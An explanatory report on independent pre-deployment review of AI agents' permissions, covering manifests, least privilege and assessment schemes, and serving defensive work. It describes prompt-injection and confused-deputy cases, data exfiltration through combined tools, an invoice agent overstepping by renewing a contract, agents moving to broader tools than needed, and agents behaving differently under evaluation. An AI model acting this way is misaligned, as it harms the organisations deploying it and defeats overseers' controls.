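# Independent review of an AI agent's tools and permissions before deployment

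## What is reviewed, and what independent means

An AI agent is a language model that chooses actions toward a goal and carries them out with tools. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as reading a file, querying a database or sending an email. Before an agent is deployed, an independent reviewer, someone who had no part in building it, can read the full list of what it is allowed to do, ask what each item is for, and press the team to remove whatever the task does not need. Organisations have long run comparable checks on software designs and on their employees' access rights. For agents, the practice is newer and inconsistent. In a survey by the software company Syskit, 43% of respondents had completed a thorough permission review before deployment.

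No published trial compares agents deployed with and without an independent review. The argument for review is based partly on measurements of the permissions agents hold and partly on evidence from older fields, which deserves less weight.

### How an agent comes to act

The model in an agent only produces text. A layer of ordinary software, the harness, gives it instructions and context, reads its output and makes the tool calls. For example, a support desk might use an agent to summarise customers' cases and draft replies. When a member of staff asks for a summary of one case, the harness sends the model the request, its standing instructions and a description of each available tool. The model's output names a tool, "read a case", and a case number. The harness calls the tool, adds the result to the context and sends everything to the model again. This repeats until the model or a rule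 in the software ends it, and the agent returns its summary. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) divide the same loop into six steps in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a working draft that is not yet an internet standard. They add that a tool call may go to another agent.

The case system restricts access, so the agent needs credentials, such as a login, key or token. Each credential has a scope, which limits the actions it allows, the resources it covers and how long it lasts. Kasselman and colleagues say the model must never have access to the credentials, because an attacker could manipulate it into disclosing them.

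An agent's declared permission is what its documentation or its author says it can do, for instance "looks up orders". Its effective permission is what its credentials and environment let it do, which may include deleting the orders. Neither establishes what the organisation meant to allow. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, ask whether the right person authorised this particular action within the intended scope, which a valid credential does not establish. In an example from OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), an invoice agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The rules permit the vendor and the amount, but nobody gave the agent the job of entering into contracts.

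Many agents find and call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. According to the specification page, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the agent's software requests a list of tools from a server, which returns each tool's name, a plain-language description and the inputs it expects. The list may change over time and may differ according to the credential presented, so a list that a developer printed last month under a personal login may not match the live agent's. The server can also attach notes on how a tool behaves, but the specification requires the agent's software to treat them as untrusted unless the server is trusted, so a note that a tool "only reads" is just a declared permission.

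### The permission manifest

The reviewer works from a permission manifest, the full record of what an agent may do. Someone usually has to assemble it, because no standard format exists. The closest thing to a common package is a format that Amazon, Cursor, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel developed, described in Kirschner's *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins* (2026). It bundles MCP connections with skills, which are installable sets of instructions and scripts that an agent loads and follows. Its minimal manifest gives a specification version and a name, and the format leaves permissions, approval flows and sandboxing to whichever program runs the agent. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate and others, 2026), written jointly by six cyber agencies from five countries, lists immature standards among the things that make agents riskier. Respondents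 to a US government inquiry into agent security wanted the government to promote standards, according to *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026).

One proposal, *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026), extends the software bill of materials, an inventory of a program's components, to also record an agent's authority. Dutta and Moharir applied their form to 13 open-source agents and rated seven as having both high autonomy and high-risk tools. They treat this as a reason to review those seven first, not as a verdict on their safety. They also report that the form covers 14 of 16 relevant capabilities, compared with one for an ordinary software inventory, though they drew up the list of 16 themselves.

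*OpenPort Protocol* (2026) instead generates the list from the credential. An agent *a* can see a tool *t* only if policy allows it and ReqScopes(*t*) ⊆ Scopes(*a*), meaning that the agent's credential covers every scope the tool requires. Each tool is labeled with a risk tier and any requirement for confirmation. The credential may also include scopes that no tool requires, which the list would not show, so a reviewer would want to see the credential too. A third design, in *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), gives every tool its own manifest with a time limit and the publisher's cryptographic signature. The paper presents this design as an illustration and warns against deploying it as it stands.

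A workable manifest borrows from all of these and contains roughly the following:

- the agent's purpose, its owner and the environment it runs in
- each tool, with its source, version and side effects
- each credential, with its scope and expiry date
- permission rules: which calls go straight through and which the software refuses
- limits on files, network addresses and running code
- approval gates, the points at which an action waits for a person or a separate system to allow it
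- what the agent remembers between tasks, and which other agents it can instruct
- the logs from which someone could reconstruct an incident

Dutta and Moharir let whoever writes a manifest mark a field "unknown", so the reviewer knows where to start.

Here is part of a manifest for the support-desk agent, invented for illustration:

| Entry | Stated purpose | Credential and scope | Limit or approval gate |
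|---|---|---|---|
| Read a case | Gather facts for the summary | Service account; reads every customer's cases; no expiry | None |
| Look up an order | Check dates and amounts | Database login; reads and changes orders; no expiry | None |
| Save a draft | Leave a reply for staff to edit | Service account; writes drafts on open cases | None |
| Send an email | Answer the customer | Shared mailbox; any recipient | A person approves each message |
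| Open a web page | Consult the help centre | No credential | None; any address on the internet |
| Working folder | Hold attachments | One folder, read and write | Software empties it after each case |

The login in the second row can also change orders. This is a surplus permission, meaning an effective permission that the agent's task does not need. The first and fifth rows are a problem together. Reading cases is the agent's job, and opening help pages is reasonable, but an agent that can do both can put a customer's details into a web address and so send them to a stranger's server. A set of permissions that are each acceptable alone but together make serious harm possible is a forbidden combination.

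The manifest under review here describes one agent and is meant for the people who answer for that agent. A search for "manifest" can also return files that websites publish for all visiting agents. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a file that tells agents how to behave on a site. It might forbid clicking certain elements, require a person's confirmation before the agent follows links, or limit posts to ten an hour. *AgentManifest* (Jernalczyk, 2026) proposes a file that covers what a site offers to agents and when it expects consent. Both files express the site owner's wishes, and Marro and colleagues rely on agents choosing to comply, as search engines do with the older robots.txt file.

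### Least privilege, prompt injection and the confused deputy

Least privilege is the principle that an identity should have only the permissions its task requires. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a calendar bot that violates this principle because it can see all meeting data when it needs only the meetings of the person asking.

In conventional software, a surplus permission may go unused for years because no code path uses it. An agent, however, chooses its own actions, and text written by other people can influence its choices. Prompt injection occurs when an agent follows text in material it reads as if it were an instruction from its user. In OpenAI's example, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and the repository contains an instruction to install an unapproved package and disable a security test. OpenAI considers instructions to the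 agent a weak defence on their own. If the agent can propose a change but has no permission to merge it, and the repository's rules block the package, the agent may still waste time or propose something harmful, but the damage won't reach production.

In computer security, "confused deputy" is an older term for a program that is tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. In the classic case, as retold by the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bob may write to a file, log.txt, which Alice may only read. A compiler service runs under Bob's identity and writes its output wherever the caller asks. Alice asks it to compile a program and names log.txt as the output file, and the service overwrites the log using Bob's rights. Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a variant of this, in which a stranger uses text to exploit the user's authority.

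Agents are easy to exploit as confused deputies because they take requests in ordinary language. In one of the six agencies' scenarios, an organisation gives a patching agent broad write access across its devices. A malicious insider from outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. The attack succeeds without hidden text or broken software because the agent has permission to write to places that patching does not require.

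### How much harm remains possible

OpenAI offers three measures for assessing a deployment. The *reachable surface* is the data and systems the agent can access, what it can do there, and where it can send things. The *effective blast radius* is the harm still possible with enforced security controls in place. The *maximum completed effect* is the most serious result the agent can cause before a person or system independent of it must make a decision.

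For the support-desk agent, the reachable surface is every customer's cases, the order database, a mailbox and the entire web. Requiring approval for emails shrinks the blast radius somewhat, but data can still leave through the web. OpenAI says of a similar agent that approving outgoing messages neither undoes a sensitive read nor prevents disclosure by another permitted path. The maximum completed effect is probably the loss of all the case files or the corruption of the order records, whichever the organisation would find worse. OpenAI gives no formula for any of these, so two careful people could disagree about them, but they should agree on what counts as a control. An instruction to leave orders alone is guidance to the model, not a control, so the reviewer has to work out the blast radius as though the instruction were not there.

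In guidance from July 2026, Microsoft advises organisations to bind each agent to a preconfigured tools manifest, so that it can use only the tools on an approved list. The agent should also have its own identity, a named owner, a written purpose, and roles built around small tasks such as "create a draft ticket". Otherwise, Microsoft warns, a team might give an agent a broad "Reader" role because that is quick. When the agent later needs write access to fix what it finds, the team grants broader access than intended instead of rethinking the role. This is a vendor's advice, without measurements to support it. But a fixed list is useful to a reviewer, because tools fetched afresh from a server may differ from the ones reviewed.

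### Degrees of independence

An independent reviewer is someone who did not build the agent and is not responsible for delivering it. A manager who never touched the configuration but has promised a launch date fails the second condition. So does the named owner in Microsoft's scheme, whose job is to account for the agent rather than question it.

The nearest available reviewer is a colleague from another team, who knows the organisation's systems and can often quickly see that a role that sounds limited gives access to half the file store. But this colleague may have the same manager as the builders and share most of their assumptions, which would make the review less independent.

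A separate internal security team reports to different managers. It sees many agents, which helps it notice when several share the same key, and in some organisations it can withhold credentials until its questions are answered. It usually knows less about the agent's task, so it has to ask more questions.

An outside firm has no stake in the launch, though it may well want to be hired again. It depends on the manifest and access the client provides. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend regular third-party reviews of "privileged architectures", but not of every agent. The agencies do not say how much an outsider finds that a colleague would miss, and the available evidence on independence comes from other fields.

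### When it happens, and how it differs from testing

The review should take place after the deploying team, the people who configure the agent and put it into use, has chosen the tools, and before anyone issues real credentials. There is little to review before the tools are chosen, and removing a permission once the credentials are in use means breaking something that already works. Microsoft's list of common pitfalls includes the broad administrator role that is granted to unblock a pilot and never revisited. Effective permissions are hard to check without a credential, but a test credential with the same scopes, pointed at a copy of the real systems, largely solves this.

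Testing an agent's behaviour is separate from reviewing its tools and permissions. Testers run the agent in a sandbox, attack it and watch what it does. They learn things that no manifest contains, such as how readily the agent follows injected instructions. But the six agencies warn that agents may behave differently during evaluation. Findings about permissions don't have this weakness, because a login without the right to delete records cannot delete them, however the model behaves.

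Approving individual actions while the agent runs also differs from reviewing its tools and permissions before deployment. The Model Context Protocol recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. Surapani and colleagues go further and argue that authorisation should be decided action by action instead of through broad trust granted at the start. Their argument seems better read as a case against relying only on advance review than as a case against doing it at all. Checking each call requires a rule, and someone must already have decided, for example, that emails need approval and order lookups do not. The review lets an outsider question that decision.

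The reviewer first gets a written statement of the task, then lists what the agent can reach, working from credentials and live settings rather than descriptions. For each entry, the reviewer asks which step of the task needs it and whether a narrower scope would do. The reviewer then checks for forbidden combinations, paying attention to where outside text enters. Each entry is then kept, narrowed, put behind an approval gate or removed, and the owner records the reason. The reviewer and owner also agree on what will trigger another review. OpenAI suggests a fresh review when an agent gains new tools, data access, autonomy or execution environments. Many organisations will also want access recertification, a periodic check in which a responsible person confirms or revokes each access right, to cover permissions that nobody has changed or looked at since the last review.

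## Why the deploying team misses excess permissions

The support-desk agent only needs to look up orders, but its database login can also change them. Whoever set up that login probably tested the agent, and the tests probably passed. A capable team might leave excess permissions like this in place for several reasons. Some of the evidence for these reasons is about agents, but more of it is about server administrators, programmers and business students. One of the reasons, delivery pressure, is supported mostly by argument.

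### Tests catch missing permissions, not surplus ones

If a developer forgets to let the agent read orders, the first demonstration fails with an error message that points to the database, and the developer quickly fixes the problem. But the demonstration works without any error message if the developer also lets the agent change orders, even though it only needs to read them.

This lopsided feedback arises because tests check whether the agent has the permissions a task needs, not whether it has others. In conventional software, a test of the task can pass only if every needed permission has been granted. Any larger set of permissions also meets that condition, up to full administrator rights. A passing test is therefore evidence that the agent has enough permissions, but no evidence that it doesn't have too many. More tests of the same kind won't help, because they can only reveal further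 permissions to grant.

Developers tend to respond to failures by adding access, and nothing prompts them to remove it later. Permissions also tend to come in bundles. If a task needs three permissions and the smallest ready-made role that includes them has twenty, an agent assigned that role will pass every test with seventeen permissions it doesn't need.

Server administrators face a similar problem when a legitimate user can't open a file. The right fix allows that access and nothing else. In *How Do System Administrators Resolve Access-Denied Issues in the Real World?*, Xu, Naing and colleagues (2017) found that 38.1% of the cases they studied introduced a security misconfiguration. Many of these came from trial and error, with administrators changing settings they only partly understood until the error went away. *Multiview*, a later paper on the same problem, warns that people may not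 notice a fix grants too much access until someone exploits it. The finding probably carries over to agent developers, because getting an agent past a refused tool call is much the same job.

Automated software also accumulates permissions it doesn't need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a finding that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows, scripts that build and publish software automatically, had more privileges than they needed. It also cites one vendor's analysis in which cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions. According to the paper, excess permissions persist because their holders never use most of them. Some of the unused permissions in the vendor's analysis may still be necessary, since a backup system might go years without restoring anything but still need permission to do so.

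Agents may use permissions they don't need. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested eleven models on tasks where a less powerful tool was enough, and many quickly switched to broader tools after a setback. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 violated least privilege less than 10% of the time. However, *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* reports that six of eleven agents violated it in more than 30% of cases across 544 scenarios.

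A demonstration may succeed even when the agent lacks a permission it needs. If the order-lookup tool fails and the agent also has a general database tool, it may use that instead, and the team will see a success. The test log will show the general tool in use, which makes it look necessary. A reviewer who is told that the agent used a tool in testing should ask whether a narrower one would have worked.

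Some tests do detect excess permissions. A developer can use the agent's login to try to change an order in a copy of the database and confirm that the database rejects the change. The developer can also remove permissions one at a time and rerun the ordinary tests, although this will wrongly mark a permission as unnecessary if only a rare step needs it. Neither test takes long, but someone has to think of trying things the agent was never meant to do, which is harder for people who know its intended use.

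### Builders read the list with its intended use in mind

People who know something tend to overestimate how much of it others know, a bias called the curse of knowledge. *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber, 1989) tested whether money, practice or a market would remove it. First, 51 business students read reports on eight companies, with figures up to 1979, and predicted each company's earnings for 1980. Other students then read the same reports with the real 1980 earnings included and tried to guess the first group's average prediction. They should have ignored the real figure, since the first group hadn't seen it.

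They didn't manage to. Their guesses leaned toward the real earnings, which Camerer and colleagues express as a weighted average:

guess = *w* × (real earnings) + (1 − *w*) × (first group's average prediction)

*w* is 0 for a person with no bias and 1 for a person who assumes that everyone else knows the real figure. If the first group predicted $3.00 a share and the company earned $4.00, a guess of $3.40 would mean that *w* = 0.4.

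Paying students a dollar for each accurate guess did not eliminate the bias. Students who also learned the right answer after every guess did no better than those who were only paid, although these groups had only 13 and 19 people. Trading assets whose value depended on the first group's predictions reduced the bias by about half. This may be partly because the less biased traders were slightly more active.

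The builder of an agent has private knowledge of what each permission is for. Someone who chose the order login so that the agent could check delivery dates will see "reads and changes orders" in the manifest and think of delivery dates. To notice the problem, they have to imagine what a person without that purpose could do with the login, such as a fraudster who writes instructions into a support case. The experiment suggests that telling builders to try harder wouldn't help much. However, students guessing earnings forecasts are very different from engineers reading access lists, so this is weak evidence about agent builders.

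Hinds's 1999 work on what she called the curse of expertise suggests something similar. According to a summary by the consultancy Think Insights, experts underestimated how long novices would take and how many errors they would make. This work, too, is only indirectly related to security.

An API is the set of functions that a piece of software offers to other programs, and an API blindspot is a misunderstanding of what one of those functions can do. In *API Blindspots*, Oliveira, Lin and colleagues (2018) recruited 109 developers, 70 professionals and 39 students. Each developer answered questions about six short pieces of Java code, four of which contained a function known to cause security mistakes.

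In one puzzle, developers had to choose the correct statement out of five about a function meant to change the date on a server. The function passed whatever text the caller supplied to the operating system as part of a command, so a caller could add a shutdown command after the date and also turn off the server. The correct statement was that the function might do more than change the date. A team that describes the order login as "looks up orders" is making a very similar mistake to a developer who missed this.

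The odds of a correct answer were 0.44 times as high when the code contained a blindspot (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 0.63). A developer who got 70% of the ordinary puzzles right would therefore get about 51% of those with a blindspot right. The developers were roughly as confident about both kinds. Neither years of programming nor skill in Java predicted who would spot the problem, but the estimate for years of programming was too imprecise to rule out an effect. Blindspots reduced accuracy more in complex code and in functions that read or write data, which is much of what an agent's tools do, but Oliveira and colleagues treat both findings as preliminary.

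Brun, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Blindspots in Python and Java APIs Result in Vulnerable Code*, repeated the experiment with 129 new developers and 22 Python APIs and found the same effect, but stronger. They concluded that experience and education alone do not solve the problem, and that developers need tools that point out blindspots as they write code.

The original study complicates the case for outside review, because in the date puzzle developers were reviewing somebody else's function, and they still did worse on puzzles of this kind. Oliveira and colleagues had deliberately avoided mentioning security, and they cite earlier research in which developers adopted a security mindset when prompted. They recommend separate teams for functionality and security, but their experiment did not compare separate teams with mixed ones. Much of the benefit of outside review probably comes from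 asking "what else could this do?" A builder could ask that too, though a reviewer has the advantage of having no other job to do.

### Permissions arrive by inheritance and copying

Sometimes nobody on the team chose the surplus permissions, and the agent inherited them from a setup that served someone else's needs. A developer may start the agent under a personal login, reuse a service account from an earlier project, or paste a configuration from a tutorial. An installed skill brings its own scripts, and its author may understate what they can do.

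For agents, the evidence on this comes mostly from a survey answer. *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) reports that 9% of respondents to the Syskit survey let an agent inherit the full permissions of whoever deployed it. With inherited permissions, an agent that a finance director deploys to format reports may be able to read the payroll.

A 2011 study of Android phone apps shows in much more detail how surplus permissions get into software, though it is now dated. At the time, each app listed the permissions it wanted, and users accepted the list when they installed it. The researchers tested Android itself to find out which functions required which permissions. They then built a program that calculated the maximum set of permissions an app could need and compared it with what the app requested.

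They ran it on 940 apps and found that about a third requested something unnecessary. In a sample of 40 that they also checked by hand, the program flagged 18 and the researchers confirmed 17. They traced many of the extra permissions to ordinary mistakes:

- Developers chose permissions whose names sounded relevant. Two permissions for checking network and wifi status had similar names, and developers often requested both when they needed one.
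- They requested permissions for work that another app did. Of the apps that asked for the camera unnecessarily, 81% just opened the phone's own camera app, which already had permission.
- They copied code and advice from message boards, some of it wrong.
- They left in permissions from testing, such as one for faking the phone's location.
- They requested a permission because one function in a group required it, though their app used only the others.

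Developers requested excess permissions partly because Android's documentation was incomplete. It specified the permissions for 78 functions, while the researchers found permission checks on 1,259. Of the apps with excess permissions, 56% had one extra and 94% had four or fewer. The researchers took this as a sign that developers were trying to request the right permissions but getting confused. They also noted that developers had a reason to request extra permissions from the start, because an app that added one in a later version would lose automatic updates. A team deploying an agent has a similar incentive if it has to wait two weeks for each access request.

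The one-third figure can't be applied to agents, which do different work on different systems and don't run fixed code. The mistakes seem more likely to carry over, since developers still choose permissions by name, copy from the web and forget to clean up after testing. Defaults may matter even more. An Android developer had to request each permission, whereas a GitHub workflow receives an access token automatically and its author has to narrow the token's permissions. That might explain some of why nearly all GitHub workflows had excess permissions, compared with a third of Android apps. An agent that runs under somebody's login is closer to the GitHub workflow.

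### A written prohibition looks like a control

A team may know about a dangerous permission but believe it has dealt with the risk by instructing the agent not to use it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads instructions that developers write in ordinary English in a file called CLAUDE.md. It also has settings that block actions regardless of what the model decides. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, collected 481 public CLAUDE.md files and examined how many of their security rules had a matching built-in control.

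Software first extracted 4,661 lines or sentences containing words such as "must", "never" or "do not". A language model classed 870 of these as security rules, then judged whether Claude Code offered a control that could apply each rule without extra code. Two security practitioners independently reviewed 180 of the extracts without seeing the model's answers.

The share of rules with a matching control depends on what counts as a match. The language model found a match for 16.6% of the rules, and a practitioner using a loose standard put the share at 14.3%. Under the strict standard, where the control must cover the whole rule, the estimate was 4.4% (95% confidence interval, 2.6% to 6.7%). Yan gives the range as about 4 to 16% and treats the strict estimate as the main result.

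Some examples show why the share is so low. If a developer writes "do not run rails credentials", a built-in control can block that exact command. "Never commit secrets or tokens" has no matching control, because the built-in controls can recognise commands and file locations but cannot search a file's contents for secrets. A rule to publish a package only when cutting a release has only a partial match, because a control can block the publishing command or ask for approval every time but can't detect whether a release is under way.

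A rule's wording doesn't reliably indicate whether it has a match. The language model matched 23% of rules with "never" and 19% of rules with "do not", with overlapping margins of error. Yan describes the file as a "write-only" channel, meaning that the developer states a rule and gets no feedback on whether anything will enforce it. Mistakes in code, by contrast, often produce an error.

This result has several limits. In 50 sampled files that a practitioner read in full, the search for rule words found 63 of the 95 security rules (66.3% recall), and the rules it missed might differ from those it found. The study's sample leans toward new and obscure projects. Yan also counted whether a matching control existed without checking whether the developer had turned it on, so the share of rules in force through built-in controls could be lower than 4%. But a team might enforce a rule elsewhere,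 for instance with a program that scans code for secrets before anyone can save it to the shared repository, so the study cannot show how many of these projects were unprotected.

Yan also did not ask developers what they believed. The claim that they mistake instructions for controls is inferred from the lack of feedback, but the inference is reasonable because instructions often work. Yan cites an experiment in which agents took no out-of-scope actions when their instructions included a sentence stating the scope. When the researchers removed that sentence, the rate of out-of-scope actions rose to 17.1%. A team that tested only with the sentence in place would have seen no out-of-scope actions and could easily have concluded that the agent was unable to take them.

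Survey answers suggest that organisations rely on instructions. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Most agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat. But when asked for their two main controls, about a quarter named explicitly defining what an agent may do, which ranked last. Instructions and constraints built into the AI ranked near the top.

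### Deadlines and unclear ownership

A developer who removes a permission takes the blame if the agent stops working. The benefit is preventing an incident that might happen perhaps a year later, when the developer is on another project. Under pressure to launch within days, the developer will usually leave the permission alone.

Deadline pressure is a plausible cause of surplus permissions, but the evidence is thin. In the survey Zorz describes, 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards, but this doesn't establish why. In the same article, Raghu Nandakumara, an executive at the security company Illumio, suggests a reason. He says it is hard to decide what a new agent should be allowed to do, and nobody wants to disrupt the workflow that made it useful, so organisations plan to restrict it once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes".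 He sells security products, and this is his impression rather than a measurement. Testing whether pressure causes surplus permissions would require something like a comparison of similar agents built under tight and loose deadlines.

Unclear ownership could also lead a team to miss excess permissions. The builders may assume that the security team will check the access list, while the security team assumes that the builders requested only what they needed. Oliveira and colleagues cite interviews in which software developers took a "not-my-problem" attitude to security and relied on other people or processes to handle it. The problem may grow as organisations use more agents. In November 2026 Microsoft announced that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in its management product, Agent 365, and listed "who owns each agent" among the questions this raised. Nandakumara proposes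 that the business leader who approved the use should own the outcome, and that the head of security should own the limits on access.

An independent review could make the deploying team more likely to miss excess permissions, if builders check less carefully because they expect someone else to check. No source here measures whether this happens with agents, but the possibility is a good reason to have the team justify each permission in writing before the review.

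The Syskit survey is the best available look at how often organisations check at all. Syskit's *State of M365 governance report 2026* (2026) draws on answers from 327 IT and security decision-makers at US and UK organisations with at least 500 employees, which the polling company Censuswide collected between May and July 2026. These are the main results on AI, as Poireault reports them:

| Answer | Share of respondents |
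|---|---|
| Completed a thorough review of permissions and oversharing before deploying AI tools | 43% |
| Confident they can see which agents are active and what those agents can reach | 91% |
| Have a formal policy on what AI agents may access | 22% |
| Let an agent inherit the full permissions of whoever deployed it | 9% |

The respondents were similarly confident about access in general, with 83% saying they knew exactly who could access sensitive data at any moment. Only 4% could produce a complete access report for an outside auditor within an hour, though someone might know who has access and still need a day to document it. But Syskit also found that 58% admitted confidential content was accessible to departments that shouldn't see it, which is harder to reconcile with knowing and controlling who has access.

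Syskit sells software for managing Microsoft 365 permissions, so it benefits when the problem looks serious. The survey's questions were about AI tools, such as Microsoft's Copilot, that work across a company's files. A "thorough review" in this survey may not have been independent or have covered any particular agent's tools and credentials.

The finding that roughly half of organisations skip a full review seems fairly reliable, though it depends on what people are willing to admit. ShareGate's *Nearly 1 in 3 Organizations Report AI-Driven Data Exposure Incidents*, a press release from another vendor, reports that 51% of organisations had completed an organisation-wide governance review since enabling Microsoft's AI tools. This is close to Syskit's 43%, although ShareGate's question was different because it covered reviews done after the tools were on. The confidence figure is too weak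 to rely on heavily. Çıtak (2026) describes a survey of 235 senior security leaders, by Cybersecurity Insiders and the identity-management vendor Saviynt, in which 92% said they lacked full visibility into their AI identities and 95% doubted they could detect or contain misuse of agents. Syskit's own preview also describes a 91% figure differently, as confidence that AI would show users only content they are authorised to see.

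### What builders know that an outsider doesn't

There is a good argument for leaving the permission list to the people who wrote it, because they know what the agent does. A reviewer might see no reason for the support-desk agent to write drafts on cases, even though drafting is half its purpose, or might remove a permission that it needs only once a month, when staff reconcile refunds. In the Android results, most of the apps with excess permissions had only one to four extra, which also suggests that builders who have to pick permissions individually get most of them right.

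Removing access the agent needs can also lead to new excess permissions. The agent fails in production, and somebody has to fix it quickly. Xu and colleagues found administrators granting too much access in this situation. The agent could end up with broader access than it had before the review, and nobody would review the change.

The builder's knowledge of the task is a strong reason for the reviewer to ask before removing a permission, but a weaker reason to skip the review. Builders mostly know what the task needs, not everything the login allows. The builder of a support-desk agent can say at once that it looks up delivery dates, but usually won't check whether the same login can cancel a delivery unless someone else asks. An outside reviewer can fail too, for instance by approving nearly everything. But a reviewer who doesn't know why a permission is there has to ask, and if the builder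 can't name the step that uses it, the permission is probably unnecessary.

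## Choosing the reviewer

A good reviewer knows enough about the system to ask useful questions and loses nothing if the launch is delayed. Few people meet both conditions. For the support-desk agent, the realistic candidates are a colleague from another team, the organisation's security team, an outside firm and an AI model. The comparison below is based on judgement rather than a trial.

| Reviewer | Knowledge of the system | Pressure to launch | Cost and delay | Access to sensitive details |
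|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague from another team | Good | Some, if the builders have the same manager | A few hours of work | Often has it already |
| Internal security team | Good on shared systems, weaker on the agent's task | Little | Staff time, and perhaps a queue | Usually authorised |
| Outside firm | Poor at first | Little, though it wants repeat business | A fee, a contract and often weeks of waiting | Needs a confidentiality agreement |
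| AI model | Only what someone gives it | None of its own, but its instructions may come from the builders | Minutes, at low cost | Depends on where the model runs |

For most agents, the best choice is probably someone from the internal security team or, failing that, a colleague who reports to a different manager. Either can look up what a role or login really allows. An outside firm makes more sense when the agent could do serious damage or customers want assurance from outside the organisation. An AI model is cheap enough to run on every manifest, but it shouldn't be the only reviewer.

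Reviewers don't need to see any passwords or keys. They only need to know what each one gives access to, and they can run tests with a test credential. Other sensitive information is harder to withhold. For example, a reviewer who doesn't know that the case files include medical details will underestimate the harm from a leak.

### NIST's independent assessors

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls for government systems. One control, CA-2, covers how an organisation should assess whether its other controls work. An addition to CA-2, called CA-2(1), requires independent assessors.

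myctrl.tools' *CA-02(01) Control Assessments*, which reproduces the text, explains independence as impartiality. Assessors must have no conflict of interest, actual or perceived, over the system's development, operation or management. They must not assess their own work or act as managers or employees of the organisation they serve. The word "perceived" rules out some people who would in fact be fair, such as an engineer whose bonus depends on the same product.

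The ban on employees, read strictly, would also exclude an internal security team. The Aerospace Corporation, which advises the US government on space systems, instead asks for assessors from outside the chain of command. This condition is easier to apply inside a company, because a security team that doesn't report to the agent's business owner can meet it.

*CA-2 Control Assessments* gives the procedure. Adapted to an agent, it looks like this:

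- Choose a reviewer with the right skills for the system.
- Write a plan, and have the person who will approve the launch agree to it before the review starts.
- Check whether each control is correctly set up, works as intended and achieves its purpose.
- Write a report and send it to people named in advance.
- Repeat the review at a set interval.

With an agreed plan, a team can't drop an awkward credential from the review once it sees what the reviewer is likely to ask about. Naming the recipients in advance means that the builders won't be the only people who read the findings.

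The plan should also specify how thorough the review will be. NIST (2024) lets the customer define an assessment's depth and coverage for a related set of requirements. For the support-desk agent, the plan might have the reviewer test every credential that can change or send something, and only read the settings for the rest.

According to a NIST FAQ (2016), an independent assessor is necessary only for systems that the organisation rates as moderate or high impact. FedRAMP, the US government's approval scheme for cloud services, is stricter. *CA-2 (01) Control Assessments* from myctrl.tools lists the requirement at FedRAMP's low level too. A company with hundreds of agents will probably want a cut-off like NIST's.

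The fact that many organisations follow these controls is not evidence that independence works. The Aerospace Corporation states that independent assessment reduces bias and uncovers blind spots, but gives no figures.

### Google's checks on apps that want restricted data

Google lets outside apps work with its users' data, such as files in Google Drive. Each app requests permissions called scopes, and Google classifies some of the broad ones as restricted.

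Under Google's *Restricted scope verification*, the developer works out the narrowest scopes the app needs and declares them in Google's console. Google then checks the request. If the app accesses restricted data from or through a third-party server, it also needs a yearly security assessment by a Google-approved assessor. Apps for personal use and apps still in testing are among the exceptions.

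Google tells developers to complete its other requirements and wait for its Trust and Safety team to contact them before starting the security assessment. This order is worth copying, because there is little point in paying someone to test how safely an agent handles a permission it shouldn't have.

According to Google's *Security Assessment*, the assessor checks that the app can handle data securely and delete it on request, then issues a "letter of validation". The requirements come from a framework that, according to App Defense Alliance's *Cloud Application Security Assessment (CASA)*, builds on a public standard from OWASP, a software security nonprofit. Bishop Fox, a security company that does these assessments, first has the developer complete a survey to work out the size of the job. It then tries to break into the app, reviews the cloud or host setup, and has the developer fill in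 a security questionnaire.

The app has to pass again every year. Google may demand a higher level of assurance if the app gains users or changes how it handles data. An app that has passed at the highest level stays at that level.

Google used to rely more on developers' own checks. In an older procedure, the App Defense Alliance's *Complete your CASA*, developers uploaded their scan results and the scanning tools' settings. D'Mello (2024), in *Casa verification*, quotes Google's notice to developers that it no longer offered the self-scan option to apps using restricted scopes.

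The cost of an assessment may lead developers to request fewer permissions. In *CASA Assessment*, a thread on a developers' forum, Temple (2026) expected to pay at least $675 per app. Another developer replied that a less powerful scope is often enough and avoids the assessment. Two forum posts are weak evidence, but the incentive is plausible. An organisation could create a similar one by giving a quick check to agents that only read from one system and a full review to any agent that can change live records. Some teams would then ask for permissions just below the threshold or split one agent into two, so somebody would have to watch for that.

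The assessor tests how an app handles data, while Google judges whether the app's request for scopes is justified. A letter of validation therefore doesn't show that the app needs all its scopes. Similarly, a company that hires a firm to attack its agent could easily assume, mistakenly, that the firm has also questioned the permission list.

Google's scheme works partly because Google controls the data and can refuse access. An internal reviewer needs a similar power, or at least direct contact with whoever issues the credentials.

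### How much reviewers find

None of the experiments described here had people review an agent's permissions. The closest evidence comes from threat modelling, in which people study a description of a system and list what an attacker could do to it.

STRIDE is a threat-modelling method from Microsoft whose name stands for six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (being able to deny an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Analysts draw a diagram of how data moves through the system, match each part to the kinds of threat that apply to it, then work through a checklist for each match.

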